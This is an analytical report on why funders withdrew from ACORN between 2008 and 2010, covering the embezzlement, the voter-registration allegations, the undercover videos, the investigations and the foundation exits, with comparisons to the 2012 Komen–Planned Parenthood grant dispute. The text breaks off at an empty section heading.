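# How public controversy makes funders leave: ACORN and the Komen–Planned Parenthood dispute

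## Who were ACORN, Komen and Planned Parenthood, and how did each depend on its funders?

The Association of Community Organizations for Reform Now (ACORN) was an American network of neighborhood groups that campaigned for low-income families. Its foundation and government funders withdrew between 2008 and 2010, after an embezzlement scandal and a set of undercover videos, and it closed. Planned Parenthood runs clinics across the United States that provide contraception, cancer screening and abortion. In early 2012, the breast-cancer charity Susan G. Komen for the Cure decided to stop its grants to Planned Parenthood. The public protested, and within days Planned Parenthood had received more in new donations than Komen had given it in all of 2011.

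When ACORN announced in March 2010 that it would disband, its spokesman blamed "declining revenue", according to *ACORN disbanding because of money woes, scandal* (MPR News, 2010). *Komen drops plans to cut Planned Parenthood grants* (Crary, 2012) reports that Planned Parenthood, by its own count, had received over $900,000 in new gifts by the day Komen reversed its decision to cut the grants. ACORN and Planned Parenthood both received grants from foundations, charities or governments, but they differed greatly in size and sources of income, which explains some of the difference in outcome.

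### ACORN before June 2008

Wade Rathke founded ACORN in 1970. By 2009 its general counsel was claiming 500,000 members, according to *ACORN* (2011), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress. *For ACORN Video Is Only Latest Crisis* (Leonnig and Mostrous, 2009), a Washington Post investigation, reported more than 400,000 members and offices in 75 cities. The members campaigned for higher minimum wages and against predatory lending (loans on terms that exploit the borrower). ACORN's staff also counseled homeowners facing foreclosure, helped people with tax returns and ran voter-registration drives. By ACORN's own estimate, the drives signed up more than 2 million new voters between 2003 and 2008.

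That last number comes from The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Local Affiliates Seek to Rise From the Ruins* (2010), which also describes how ACORN governed itself. The boards of many affiliates consisted entirely of low- and moderate-income people from the neighborhoods ACORN served. John Atlas, who wrote a history of ACORN, thought this made it more accountable to the poor than most antipoverty groups were. Choosing board members this way also left the boards short of people who knew accounting, finance or law, and ACORN's successor in California recruited people with those skills.

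The full extent of ACORN's network was also hard to determine. Representative Darrell Issa, the Republican who led a House investigation of it, counted nearly 200 entities, some of them tax-exempt and some political. Senate Finance Committee staff, who looked only for tax-exempt organizations, found 42 with some affiliation to ACORN. The parent body was not tax-exempt, but the staff concluded that millions of charitable dollars reached it through affiliates that were. According to Truthdig's *ACORN's Money Tree Has Many Branches*, Project Vote, a voter-mobilization group that drew its leaders from ACORN, paid ACORN and one of its affiliates $5.4 million in 2006. A foundation that gave to Project Vote was therefore indirectly supporting ACORN. Because of these links, bad news about one entity could worry the funders of all the others.

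Given ACORN's structure, even the size of its budget was in dispute. Leonnig and Mostrous put it at $25 million a year, about 10 percent of it from the federal government. ACORN's chief executive, Bertha Lewis, gave a range of $20 million to $25 million for all offices combined, while its president, Maude Hurd, had given $50 million in a handbook for liberal activists. *On the Money Trail*, a hostile article in the conservative magazine *The American Spectator*, reports both Lewis's and Hurd's figures, and its writer thought even $50 million was too low.

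The federal share was equally contested. The Washington Examiner's *Tax dollars help fund ACORN* (2009) put it at about 40 percent, but about 10 percent is a better, though rough, estimate for ACORN's core. GAO's figures suggest how estimates could differ so much. Its auditors identified more than $48 million in federal awards over fiscal years 2005 to 2009, or nearly $10 million a year, which is about 39 percent of a $25 million budget. But they counted awards to any organization with at least one link to ACORN, such as a shared address or telephone number, and the money went mainly to housing work. The $25 million figure almost certainly covers fewer organizations, so the two amounts aren't comparable.

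It is harder to establish how the other nine-tenths was split between dues, foundations, unions, banks and individual donors. The Washington Examiner's list of donors, which it credited to NPR, included $4 million from the Service Employees International Union in 2006–07 and, since 1993, $2.4 million from the JP Morgan Chase Foundation and $1.3 million from the Ford Foundation. The American Spectator counted at least $106.9 million in donations from foundations and individuals to the four main affiliates between 1993 and 2008, an average of nearly $7 million a year. When Congress moved to cut off federal money in September 2009, Lewis said the loss would matter little because ACORN got most of its income from "its members and other supporters" (The Christian Science Monitor, *ACORN scandal*). That phrase covers both dues and foundation money, but a handful of foundations can leave in the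 same month, while half a million dues-paying households are unlikely to.

ACORN also had little money in reserve. Minutes of a summer 2008 meeting, which Leonnig and Mostrous obtained, recorded more than $800,000 owed to the tax authorities and over $300,000 in unpaid medical bills, and described ACORN as "essentially 'broke' nationally".

### Susan G. Komen

Komen was much richer than ACORN and was itself a grantmaker. Nancy Brinker founded it in 1982 to keep a promise to her sister Susan, who had died of breast cancer. By 2012 it had a national office in Dallas and 122 affiliates, most covering an American city, region or state.

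The affiliates raised money locally, mainly through the Race for the Cure, a series of sponsored runs and walks. They sent at least 25 percent of the net proceeds from these events to the national office for research and spent the rest on education, screening and treatment in their own areas. The affiliates' group tax return, Susan G. Komen's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, shows that they took in $182.9 million in the year to March 2011, with the help of 67,691 volunteers. They paid out $94.1 million in grants and passed another $34.0 million to the national office for research. Local people who knew the local clinics therefore made most of the decisions on community grants, which became important when the national office tried to impose a rule on all the affiliates.

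Komen as a whole had gross income of $471.8 million in the same year, the last full one before the dispute, according to the audited accounts in Susan G. Komen's *Guided by hope*. The races and the 3-Day walks brought in $271.4 million, or 58 percent of this, and contributions another $179.5 million. American Airlines, Bank of America, General Mills and Yoplait were among the corporate partners that had each committed at least $1 million a year. Komen had few large philanthropic backers. In Susan G. Komen for the Cure's *United Against Breast Cancer* (2010), Komen's board chair described foundations and major donors as "an underdeveloped resource".

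Komen had $407.4 million in cash and investments in March 2011, but it had already promised $264.8 million to grantees. Susan G. Komen's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2011), the national office's filing, lists investment income of $6.4 million out of a total income of $209.0 million, about 3 percent. Komen could keep making grants only as long as people kept running, walking, volunteering and buying pink products. Its reputation for trustworthiness was close to being its main asset, and in 2010 it advertised a Harris Interactive poll that ranked it among the two most trusted charities in the country.

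### Planned Parenthood and the Komen grants

Planned Parenthood was larger than ACORN or Komen, with a national office and 79 affiliates whose health centers saw about three million patients in 2011. According to its *Annual Report 2011-2012*, abortions made up 3 percent of the services the centers provided, and they were the reason activists wanted funders to leave.

Planned Parenthood's total revenue was $1,199.1 million. Government grants and reimbursements supplied $542.4 million (45 percent), other payments for health services $311.5 million, and private contributions and bequests $307.5 million, including gifts from more than 656,000 individuals. Much of the government money was payment for treating patients, some of it through Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. That money therefore depended on patients coming for care rather than on a grant officer's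 yearly decision. Planned Parenthood also had reserves of $474.5 million, or about five months' spending, in unrestricted net assets, which excluded buildings, equipment and money that donors had tied to a purpose.

Komen's grants were tiny by comparison. According to Planned Parenthood, they totaled roughly $680,000 in 2011 and $580,000 in 2010 and went to at least 19 of its affiliates (Associated Press, 2012). The 2011 sum is about 0.06 percent of Planned Parenthood's revenue and 0.2 percent of the private giving it received. The comparison is fair because the affiliates' figures in the annual report come from fiscal years that ended during 2011. Government funding was some 800 times as large as Komen's, so if losing any funder could have threatened Planned Parenthood the way losing funders threatened ACORN, it was the government.

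The grants were small for Komen too, so the dispute was hardly about the money. The $680,000 for Planned Parenthood equals about 0.7 percent of the $93 million that Komen and its affiliates gave to more than 1,900 nonprofit organizations for community health in the year to March 2012.

The national percentage understates how much the grants mattered in particular places. They averaged at most about $36,000 for each of 19 affiliates, and all of the money went to breast health. Over five years Komen paid for nearly 170,000 of the more than 4 million breast exams at Planned Parenthood's centers, or about 4 percent, and for some 6,400 of 70,000 mammogram referrals, or 9 percent, according to AuntMinnie's *Komen group cuts breast screening funds*. A few affiliates relied on Komen much more. KFF Health News' *Uproar Follows Komen-Planned Parenthood Rift* gives the example of Planned Parenthood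 of Central Texas, in Waco, which relied heavily on Komen to screen, diagnose and treat women across ten counties.

### Kinds of funder and kinds of grant

Komen was a charity that raised money from the public and passed part of it on as grants. Its donors could respond to a grant they disliked, or to the end of one they liked, by withholding their money, and Komen's income would fall within a season of fundraising races. The Ford Foundation and the Charles Stewart Mott Foundation, which both supported ACORN, are endowed foundations, which spend their own invested wealth and do not need public donations. Their trustees may still fear bad press, hostile politicians or the loss of allies, but the income continues. Both foundations had nevertheless stopped supporting ACORN by the autumn of 2009, according to a Washington Post list that Atlantic Yards Report reproduced, so independence from donors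 evidently did not guarantee steady support for a controversial group. Governments answer to voters, and companies to customers.

A restricted grant pays for a named activity, as Komen's paid for breast screening. General support can pay for anything within the grantee's mission, including rent, salaries, bookkeeping and lawyers. When a restricted grant ends, the activity it paid for may end too, but the rest of the organization carries on. Losing general support weakens the whole organization, and during a scandal this happens when the grantee most needs accountants and lawyers. ACORN could not lawfully spend federal money on voter registration, and much of that money paid for housing work. This is probably why its spokesman told Leonnig and Mostrous that the loss of federal support would have "a negligible impact on our core operations". He may have been right about the federal money alone.

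Funders can leave in several ways. A funder that suspends a grant stops paying for a time and leaves open whether it will resume. The Needmor Fund, a $25 million family foundation in Toledo, Ohio, suspended its grants to ACORN's affiliates for four months in 2008, after the embezzlement became public, and then resumed them, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Termination ends a grant early. Non-renewal is quieter, since the funder pays what it has promised and then gives nothing more. Komen chose non-renewal, honoring existing agreements but barring Planned Parenthood from new ones. Komen's Connecticut affiliate had a $38,000 grant to Planned Parenthood that ran until June 2012, and its board president said it would not pull the money, according to the Associated Press' *State Komen Affiliate Opposed Planned Parenthood Ruling From The Start*.

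A suspension is formally the mildest of these, because it can end in full reinstatement, but its effect depends on how much cash the grantee has. An organization with five months' spending in reserve can survive a four-month suspension, but one that already owes back taxes may not last long enough to win the funder back.

### Exit, cascade and contagion

*Funder exit* is a funder's decision to suspend, end or not renew its support of a grantee. A *defunding cascade* occurs when several funders leave the same grantee within a short time, whatever the cause. ACORN clearly suffered one. *Exit contagion* is the narrower claim that one funder's exit makes other funders more likely to leave. Showing contagion requires evidence that some of the later funders would have stayed if the earlier ones had, and the order of departures alone is not enough to show this.

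In the week after the ACORN videos appeared, the Senate voted to keep federal housing money from ACORN, and on the Thursday the House voted to block all federal funds. That same Thursday, Governor Sonny Perdue of Georgia told state offices to give ACORN no contracts. The Christian Science Monitor was already predicting a "ripple effect", in which states and charities would follow Congress and withdraw. Perdue may have been following Congress, but he could also watch the videos himself, and he might have given the same order if Congress had done nothing. If a grantee's funders are all reacting to the same news, it has to answer the news to each of them separately. If they are reacting to one another, persuading the first one to stay could keep many of the others.

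## What was ACORN accused of, and what did investigators find?

ACORN's funders faced three scandals in the fifteen months from June 2008: an embezzlement by the founder's brother, accusations of voter-registration fraud during the 2008 presidential campaign, and the undercover videos. The embezzlement was real, and ACORN's managers had hidden it. Some canvassers had forged registration forms, and ACORN's way of rewarding them broke the law in at least one state, but investigators found no sign that the forgeries led to false votes. The videos showed employees giving very bad advice, though the prosecutors who reported on the videos found no crime.

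### The embezzlement

ACORN's many entities ran their money through Citizens Consulting, a New Orleans company that Dale Rathke, Wade's brother, controlled. He took $948,607.50 in 1999 and 2000, according to *ACORN's Dilemma and Ours* (Cohen, 2008). The company's books showed the money as a loan (*Money Misappropriated at Two Charities*, The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2008, citing The New York Times).

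According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Report of the Attorney General on the Activities of ACORN in California* (2010), the executives who found out about the embezzlement told neither the police nor most of the board, and they signed an agreement under which the Rathke family would repay the money. Dale Rathke stayed on the staff, and Wade went on running ACORN. According to Capital Research Center's *The $1 Million Embezzlement at ACORN*, a hostile account, ACORN also promised the family that it would keep the matter secret.

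The family repaid $30,000 a year from 2001, a rate that would have taken almost 32 years to clear the debt. By the summer of 2008 it had repaid $210,000 by Cohen's figure, or $270,000 by the Capital Research Center's, leaving over 70 percent unpaid. An anonymous donor then offered to pay the rest. E-mails between ACORN executives, which The New York Times obtained that August, identified the donor as Drummond Pike, a friend of Wade Rathke's and the founder and chief executive of the Tides Foundation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundation Leader Covers Charity's Debt* (2008) reported that Pike would neither confirm nor deny this. The offer solved ACORN's accounting problem but drew the head of a foundation into the scandal.

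A whistleblower exposed the matter in May 2008, and Dale Rathke lost his job. Wade Rathke left his post as chief organizer in June, but sources differ on whether he resigned or was fired. Rathke (2008), in *Drummond's Blog*, reposted a tribute by Pike that called it a resignation, while the law firm ACORN later hired to investigate the organization called it a "firing".

The break was incomplete. Rathke still ran ACORN International, and some people in the network complained that he was using the position to influence the rest of it. By October, ACORN's leaders were discussing a deal to give him one of the affiliates in return for a full separation, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Acorn Leaders Consider Ousting Founder* (2008). When he left in 2009, he kept control of 22 affiliates.

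In September 2008, two of ACORN's 51 board members sued to see its financial records and to force it to cut all ties with him. The rest of the board voted to withdraw the suit, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Acorn Board Votes to Drop Lawsuit*. The executive committee voted unanimously to remove the two directors, saying they were damaging ACORN by, for example, giving a confidential legal memo to the press.

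The concealment probably hurt ACORN more with its funders than the theft did. Theft happens in well-run charities too, but ACORN's senior managers hid it from the board that was supposed to supervise them, and the board then turned on members who asked questions. California's investigators similarly judged that management had undermined public confidence by covering up the theft, keeping the thief on the payroll and going after the dissenting directors, all before the hidden-camera videos were filmed.

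The size of the theft remained in dispute. In an October 2009 subpoena, Louisiana's attorney general said ACORN's own board had put the loss at $5 million. Bertha Lewis, the chief executive, denied it. State investigators searched the New Orleans headquarters on November 6, and House Oversight Committee Republicans (2012) quote a Louisiana official as saying his office had developed probable cause. But the Louisiana inquiry was still open when ACORN closed, and $948,607.50 is the only figure with a documented basis.

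### Voter registration

ACORN and its affiliate Project Vote turned in about 1.3 million registration forms nationwide in 2008. By ACORN's own account, election offices rejected almost a third of them and another third only recorded a new address, which left roughly 450,000 new voters. ACORN attributed the rejections to duplicates, incomplete forms and fraud by "low-paid field workers trying to please their supervisors".

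Republicans presented the bad forms as an attempt to steal elections. Voter fraud, in which somebody casts a vote they aren't entitled to, is different from voter-registration fraud, in which somebody hands in a false form. A canvasser who invents a name to meet a target cheats his employer, among others, by taking credit for work he hasn't done, but the false form need not lead to a vote. California's investigators found no indication, in any of the allegations against ACORN, that a false registration had led to a false vote.

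The clearest breakdown of suspicious registration forms comes from San Diego County, where the registrar sent state officials 62 cards from ACORN and a company working for the California Republican Party. Of these, 31 were non-fraudulent repeat registrations, 24 came from people too young to vote, and three came from the Republican contractor. The remaining four were fraudulent, each from a different ACORN canvasser, and the district attorney declined to prosecute. Still, California's election officials thought ACORN's drives were less disciplined than those of other groups, with substantially more rejected forms and a higher share of fraudulent ones.

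Canvassers elsewhere did face charges in Washington State, Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Wisconsin. In Miami, police arrested several in August 2009 after a tip from ACORN itself.

GAO later reviewed the federal record, and the Justice Department reported eight closed matters to it. In one, in St. Louis, all eight defendants, who had submitted forms they knew were false, pleaded guilty. Their sentences included a year's probation and, at the heavier end, six months in prison. The indictment did not accuse ACORN of wrongdoing, and it alleged that ACORN had trained these workers to do the job properly.

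The other seven closed without a federal prosecution. GAO's summary attributes this to missing or insufficient evidence, but its list of cases shows two exceptions. Federal prosecutors dropped one case because state charges were already pending and passed another to a local district attorney.

In 2009, Nevada went further than the federal government and charged ACORN itself. The state accused it of rewarding canvassers for turning in as many forms as possible, which was illegal in Nevada but not in California. ACORN, by then bankrupt, pleaded guilty to one count in 2011. The conviction was for how it paid staff, not for plotting to rig an election.

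### The videos

James O'Keefe, a 25-year-old political filmmaker, and Hannah Giles, a 20-year-old student, visited the offices of ACORN or its affiliate ACORN Housing in eight cities between July 24 and August 18, 2009. Giles appears to have gone to the Miami offices alone, on an unknown date. ACORN Housing counseled home buyers and had its own staff and budget. Giles posed as a prostitute fleeing an abusive pimp, and O'Keefe as her boyfriend, usually a law student who hoped to run for office. They asked for help with a mortgage and taxes. Later in the visit, they mentioned a group of girls from Central America, underage in most versions of the story, who would live in the house and work as prostitutes.

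Andrew Breitbart, a conservative publisher, launched a website on September 10 with the Baltimore footage, and Fox News covered it heavily the same day. O'Keefe wrote in an accompanying post that he had picked ACORN because it elected politicians and received "billions in tax money". California investigators later obtained the unedited recordings, and the state Attorney General's Office published a timeline and summaries of them. The table below lists the release dates alongside what employees actually said or did.

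| Office | Released | What happened on the full recording |
|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | September 10, 2009 | A tax adviser suggested "performing arts" as Giles's occupation and said she might claim the girls as dependents |
| Washington, D.C. | September 11 | A housing employee and an outside estate agent suggested that O'Keefe buy the house and claim not to know what went on there |
| Brooklyn | September 14 | Housing staff suggested that Giles call herself a freelancer and pass money to O'Keefe through an intermediary |
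| San Bernardino | September 15 | A receptionist proposed a massage parlor as a front and claimed to have killed her husband |
| San Diego | September 17 | An organizer explained the home-buyer program, asked about the smuggling, then telephoned a police detective |
| Philadelphia | October 21, without the staff's voices | An employee explained the loan paperwork and said ACORN could not help the girls vote |
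| Los Angeles | November 16 and 19 | One employee said ACORN would have nothing to do with the business; another said the same, led Giles to a charity for torture victims, and offered as a personal favor to ask around |
| Miami | Not released by April 2010 | A housing employee told Giles to lie about her job; an ACORN employee gave her a list of domestic-violence shelters |

The order in which the videos were released matters as much as how they were edited. Videos from the three East Coast offices where staff gave the most damaging advice came out within four days of one another. The Philadelphia video, which O'Keefe and Giles filmed on the same day as the Baltimore one, came out nearly six weeks later and without the employees' side of the conversation, because of legal disputes. The Los Angeles video, in which staff told the pair that ACORN would not help, came out in November, two months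 after Congress had voted.

The editing changed what viewers saw in other ways. O'Keefe was dressed as a 1970s pimp in the opening and closing scenes, but ACORN employees reported that he came to their offices in a shirt and tie, and he never claimed to be a pimp on the recordings. He edited the Los Angeles footage to remove much of Giles's story about being beaten and wanting to protect the girls, and the employee's statements that ACORN could not help. He released a conversation with a man in San Bernardino without explaining that the man was a neighbor who did not work for ACORN.

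The San Bernardino receptionist told police that she had seen through the couple and was playing along. The evidence supports her account fairly well. She remarked during the visit that it looked like a setup, and both her former husbands were alive.

Even unedited, the Baltimore recording shows a tax adviser explaining how to disguise the profits of prostitution. When told what the girls would be doing, the adviser replied, "I'm not hearing that." California's investigators thought the conduct in Baltimore was the worst of all, and that in Washington and Brooklyn somewhat less serious.

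ACORN first responded by firing the two Baltimore employees within a day, and it later fired the San Bernardino receptionist and two employees in Brooklyn. The case of Juan Carlos Vera, the San Diego organizer, suggests that ACORN did little checking before some of these firings. Vera spoke limited English and wasn't sure whether the couple were serious. On the evening of their visit he left a message for his cousin, a police detective, and nine days later he told his cousin about the smuggling. The head of the San Diego office heard Vera's account on September 16. The next day the video came out, ACORN fired Vera, and the local police announced that an ACORN employee had contacted one of their detectives.

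Firing the employees quickly was an understandable way to limit damage. It probably also convinced funders, who had no other information and could see that ACORN's managers were not disputing the footage, that the videos were accurate.

### The Harshbarger report and Issa's objection

In September 2009, ACORN also hired Scott Harshbarger, a former Massachusetts attorney general at the law firm Proskauer, to investigate the videos and the organization as a whole. Proskauer's *Independent ACORN Report Says Lax Governance, Rapid Growth Set Stage* (2009) notes that many people saw the videos as ACORN's "third strike", after the embezzlement and the registration allegations.

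Harshbarger published his report on December 7, after eleven weeks. He found no pattern of intentional illegal conduct by the people in the videos, who were low-level employees or volunteers, not supervisors. He did find serious management failures and made nine recommendations, including that ACORN give up some of its political work, according to The Washington Times (2009).

"No pattern" is a weaker finding than "no crime", but later accounts confused the two. According to the California report, for instance, Harshbarger concluded that no ACORN employee committed any crime in connection with the videos.

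Darrell Issa, the senior Republican on the House oversight committee, replied to Harshbarger's report the same day. "How surprising is it that a report paid for by ACORN exonerates them?" he asked, in the House Oversight Committee's *Shocking?* (2009). He argued that the federal and state investigations then under way would produce a legitimate finding. He also said nobody could trace where ACORN's charitable and taxpayer money ended and its political money began.

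It is reasonable to discount Harshbarger's report somewhat because ACORN paid for it. A client chooses the investigator and sets the scope, and ACORN badly needed a good result. His criticisms of management are more credible than his finding of no illegal conduct, since ACORN had no reason to want them. Investigators whom ACORN did not pay still had to check that finding.

### What the official investigators found

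The first official finding on the videos came from Brooklyn, where District Attorney Charles Hynes opened an investigation of three employees on September 15, 2009, the day after the Brooklyn video appeared. On March 1, 2010, he announced that "no criminality has been found", according to The Village Voice's *ACORN Committed No Crime*. Salon's *Brooklyn prosecutors clear local ACORN office* (2010) reports that an unnamed law-enforcement source told the New York Daily News the filmmakers had edited the tape "to meet their agenda". Issa's spokesman still predicted that the remaining federal and state investigations would expose ACORN as criminal, according to the Associated Press' *Brooklyn DA* (2010).

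California's findings followed on April 1. Attorney General Jerry Brown, a Democrat, had opened the inquiry at the request of a Republican governor, and his staff had watched the full recordings, interviewed witnesses and checked telephone records. Brown said that the employees had shown "terrible judgment" but "didn't commit prosecutable crimes in California", according to his office's *Brown Releases Report Detailing a Litany of Problems with ACORN* (2010).

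The legal reasoning limits how far the result vindicated ACORN. Under California law, a person who helps with a crime is liable only if somebody commits it, and a conspiracy requires at least two people who intend the crime. O'Keefe and Giles did not intend the crimes they described, so no employee could be guilty of helping or conspiring with them, however bad the advice. That argument would clear almost anyone caught in a similar sting. Brown's staff also found no evidence that any of the four California employees meant to help with a crime, and none had taken a step toward one. This finding is stronger evidence in ACORN's favor, but it covers only the California offices. Neither Brown nor Hynes had authority over Baltimore, where the conduct was worst.

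Brown's staff also found that only five of the 19 ACORN entities that had operated in California had registered with the state as charities, and only one of those five was up to date with its reports. ACORN had appealed for donations for wildfire victims but could not tell investigators how much it had raised or where the money had gone. It had not filed its 2007 state tax return. Employees in the San Diego office had thrown thousands of pages into an outdoor bin, including food-stamp applications with Social Security numbers. This was probably a civil violation of privacy law.

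Brown's office had obtained the unedited recordings by promising not to prosecute O'Keefe and Giles for making them. California forbids recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, and Brown's staff thought the facts strongly suggested that the pair had broken this law. The people they had filmed could still sue, and Vera did. O'Keefe settled with him in 2013 for $100,000, and Giles settled for $50,000. These settlements have no bearing on how well ACORN was run.

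GAO published the broadest review of the federal record in June 2011. It covered 22 closed investigations and cases, made up of the eight Justice Department matters, five at the Federal Election Commission and nine at the Department of Labor. The commission found no reason to believe a violation had occurred in three of its matters and dismissed a fourth. In the fifth, Project Vote paid a $2,200 penalty and gave up $4,415 in donations that a former director had improperly solicited. Eight of the labor matters were wage disputes, over sums as small as $59, and the ninth concerned late paperwork.

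The 22 cases cover too little to clear ACORN of wrongdoing, though some people cite them that way. The count includes only closed federal matters from fiscal years 2005 to 2009, a period that ended thirteen days after the San Diego video came out. None of the 22 concerned the videos or the embezzlement. The count excludes Nevada's case because it was a state case.

The evidence supports Issa's second point, about the money, better than his first. Brown's staff had seen no evidence that ACORN misused grants, but they had not audited it. Federal auditors examined $31.2 million of the $44.6 million in direct federal awards that GAO identified, and every agency that completed an audit found problems.

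Most of the problems were missing paperwork. ACORN Housing, for example, could not fully document $2.5 million in salaries that it had charged to a federal counseling program. In a more serious case, ACORN Associates, an affiliate with a grant of about $2 million to remove lead hazards from homes, spent $1.2 million of it on unapproved purposes, including campaign services and raising money for more grants. These findings fall well short of the "criminal enterprise" in the title of Issa's 2009 report, but he was right in at least this case to suspect that public money had gone to other work.

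### When the findings appeared

Congress voted against funding ACORN within a week of the first video, but the first finding in ACORN's favor came almost three months after the video.

| Date | Finding | Days after the first video |
|---|---|---|
| December 7, 2009 | Harshbarger: no pattern of intentional illegal conduct | 88 |
| December 23, 2009 | Congressional Research Service, which does research for Congress: no publicly reported violation of law by ACORN in connection with the videos | 104 |
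| March 1, 2010 | Brooklyn District Attorney: no crime in the Brooklyn office | 172 |
| April 1, 2010 | California Attorney General: no crime by the employees filmed in California | 203 |
| June 14, 2010 | GAO, preliminary report: first account of the closed federal cases | 277 |
| June 14, 2011 | GAO, final report: 22 closed federal matters, one set of guilty pleas | 642 |

ACORN had set April 1, 2010, as its closing date, so the California report came out as its offices were shutting. By the time of GAO's final report, ACORN had been in bankruptcy for seven months. These dates matter only for funders who left because of the videos. No inquiry cleared ACORN's managers of hiding the embezzlement, and funders who left over that in 2008 would have had no later reason to change their minds.

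## Which private funders left ACORN, and when?

Some of ACORN's private funders had left long before anyone filmed an ACORN employee. The national press first listed their exits together in October 2009, when they looked like a reaction to the videos. On October 2, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Scandals Prompt Foundations to Withdraw Money From Acorn* (2009) summarized a National Public Radio (NPR) report that major backers had suspended grants "in the wake of the video scandal". The Chronicle later corrected its account of one funder, the Annie E. Casey Foundation, which had told NPR that its money stopped in early 2009 and that it thought ACORN had spent the grants appropriately.

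A day later, The Washington Post listed five funders that had stopped supporting ACORN "over the past year and a half". Hot Air's *ACORN now losing private foundation grants* (2009), a post on a conservative blog, quotes the article at length. The Post's period goes back to the spring of 2008, so some of the exits may have been more than a year apart. The table separates them as far as the evidence allows.

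| Funder | Known support | When it left | Stated reason | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic Campaign for Human Development | $1.13 million approved for 2008–09 | Suspended June 2008; permanent November 2008 | Embezzlement and financial transparency, later also performance and partisanship | Did not return |
| Needmor Fund | About $150,000 a year | Suspended June 2008 | Embezzlement | Resumed September 2008; funded successor groups |
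| Ford Foundation | Nearly $2 million in all | About autumn 2008 | Inadequate financial controls | Perhaps a new award, suspended after the videos; willing to consider successor groups |
| Annie E. Casey Foundation | About $270,000 a year | Early 2009 | None reported; satisfied with how ACORN used the money | No plans to return |
| Marguerite Casey Foundation | About $8.1 million in all, by a hostile group's count | Between spring 2008 and October 2009 | Fiscal responsibility and management structure | No return reported |
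| Charles Stewart Mott Foundation | Not reported | Between spring 2008 and October 2009 | Fiscal responsibility and management structure | No return reported |
| Bank of America | Joint work on preventing foreclosures | Late September 2009 | Allegations in the videos | No return reported |
| Citibank | $1.5 million in all | Autumn 2009 | Awaiting the Harshbarger report | No return reported |
| Service Employees International Union | $4 million in 2006–07 | Autumn 2009 | Awaiting the Harshbarger report | No return reported |

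### The exits before the videos

Wade Rathke had expected funders to react badly to news of the theft. Pablo Eisenberg, a Georgetown University fellow, interviewed more than a dozen insiders for *After an Embezzlement, an Advocacy Group Seeks to Regain Trust* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2008). Several said that when Rathke told his senior organizers about the theft, he warned them that the news could endanger ACORN's existence. In 2008 he still believed that ACORN would have gone out of business if it had not kept the theft quiet. When the news came out, some grant makers suspended their payments, and others threatened to do so unless ACORN showed that it was improving its accountability.

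The largest documented exit of 2008 was that of the Catholic Campaign for Human Development (CCHD), the US Catholic bishops' anti-poverty program, which raises money through an annual collection in parishes. Soon after ACORN disclosed the embezzlement on June 2, CCHD suspended $1.13 million it had approved for 40 ACORN affiliates for the year starting July 1, according to Sadowski's *CCHD ends funding to ACORN over financial irregularities*. CCHD had given similar amounts in 2006 and 2007, and more than $7.3 million over ten years. The suspended grants averaged about $28,000 per affiliate and would have gone to local groups, not to the national offices where the theft took place.

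CCHD hired forensic accountants and questioned ACORN's leaders. In October, at the height of the presidential campaign, Bishop Roger Morin, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for CCHD, added a condition for lifting the suspension. According to the Archdiocese of Baltimore, he wrote to his fellow bishops that the suspension would remain until it was clear that no CCHD money would go to an organization that had engaged in unlawful activities or voter-registration fraud, even without using CCHD's money. ACORN could repair its accounts, but it had little hope of showing that none of the roughly 13,000 canvassers it had employed that year had broken the law.

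On November 8–9, two weeks before the parish collection, the subcommittee voted unanimously to make the exit permanent. The Archdiocese of Baltimore's *CCHD had cut funds to ACORN before campaign* reports that Morin told the bishops the cut was unrelated to the controversy over voter registration. That was true of the June suspension. But the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops lists "questions surrounding political partisanship" among the reasons for the November vote, along with ACORN's lack of financial transparency and its performance, so the election controversy probably helped make the suspension permanent.

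The auditors had not finished, but they had found no church money among the stolen funds, and Morin said that CCHD's local grants had reached the people they were meant for. He still cut off the affiliates' funding because CCHD couldn't tell them apart from the national organization, and ACORN was so complex that "we couldn't feel assured that we could vet all of" them.

The Needmor Fund also suspended its grants in June 2008, and in September its executive committee voted to resume them. Cohen (2009), a digest of press reports, dates the return to 2009, but Eisenberg reported the September vote on October 2, 2008. By then ACORN had appointed Bertha Lewis as interim director and hired one law firm to analyze the embezzlement, another to review its corporate structure, and accountants to propose financial controls. These steps satisfied Needmor, which may have found ACORN easier to check than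 CCHD did because it had made 20 grants to affiliates in five years, while CCHD had funded more than 320 ACORN projects in ten.

The Annie E. Casey Foundation's departure in early 2009 looks more like ordinary non-renewal. Its spokeswoman told the conservative site NewsBusters in September 2009 that the foundation had ended its program for ACORN and had no plans to fund it again. She told the Post that the grants had produced good results. Only the timing connects this exit to the embezzlement. The Edna McConnell Clark Foundation had stopped funding ACORN some time earlier, though ACORN's critics were still citing its past donations in 2009. Its director of strategic planning said the gifts belonged to a strategy the foundation had since abandoned.

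The exits of Marguerite Casey and Mott are harder to date. Both told NPR that they were worried about fiscal responsibility and management structure, which were the complaints of 2008, but the videos raised doubts about management too. Marguerite Casey's exit matters more because it may have been the largest foundation on the list. The Capital Research Center, which was hostile to ACORN, counted $3 million from it to ACORN's lead organization and $5.1 million to an affiliate, the American Institute for Social Justice. That would be roughly $1 million a year if the foundation gave the money over about eight years.

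CCHD and Annie E. Casey together had been giving about $1.4 million a year, or 5 to 6 percent of ACORN's $25 million budget. Ford's annual grants would add to that figure, and Marguerite Casey's could nearly double it if that foundation left early. These shares were modest, but the money was hard to replace because ACORN had almost nothing in reserve.

### When did Ford leave?

There are conflicting accounts of Ford's exit. Ford's spokeswoman, Fiona Guthrie, told the Post in October 2009 that the foundation had suspended funding for ACORN and its affiliates about a year earlier because of inadequate financial controls and procedures. According to Eisenberg's later account, Ford suspended a recent $500,000 award after the videos came out.

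Guthrie's date is the better evidence for when Ford's money first stopped. She was speaking on the record about her own employer's grants, and the reason she gave fits what funders knew in autumn 2008. Ford had a motive to say it had left early, since funders did not want to be known as current supporters of ACORN in October 2009. But private foundations have to list their grants in public tax filings, so a false date would have been risky.

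Both accounts could be true. Ford may have stopped paying in 2008, approved a new award in 2009 as ACORN's reforms progressed, and then held it back when the videos appeared. If so, the videos kept Ford from returning but didn't cause it to leave in 2008. If Eisenberg was mistaken about the award, Ford had already been gone for a year when the videos appeared, and there is less reason to think it was about to return.

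### Rescue money and the funders' network

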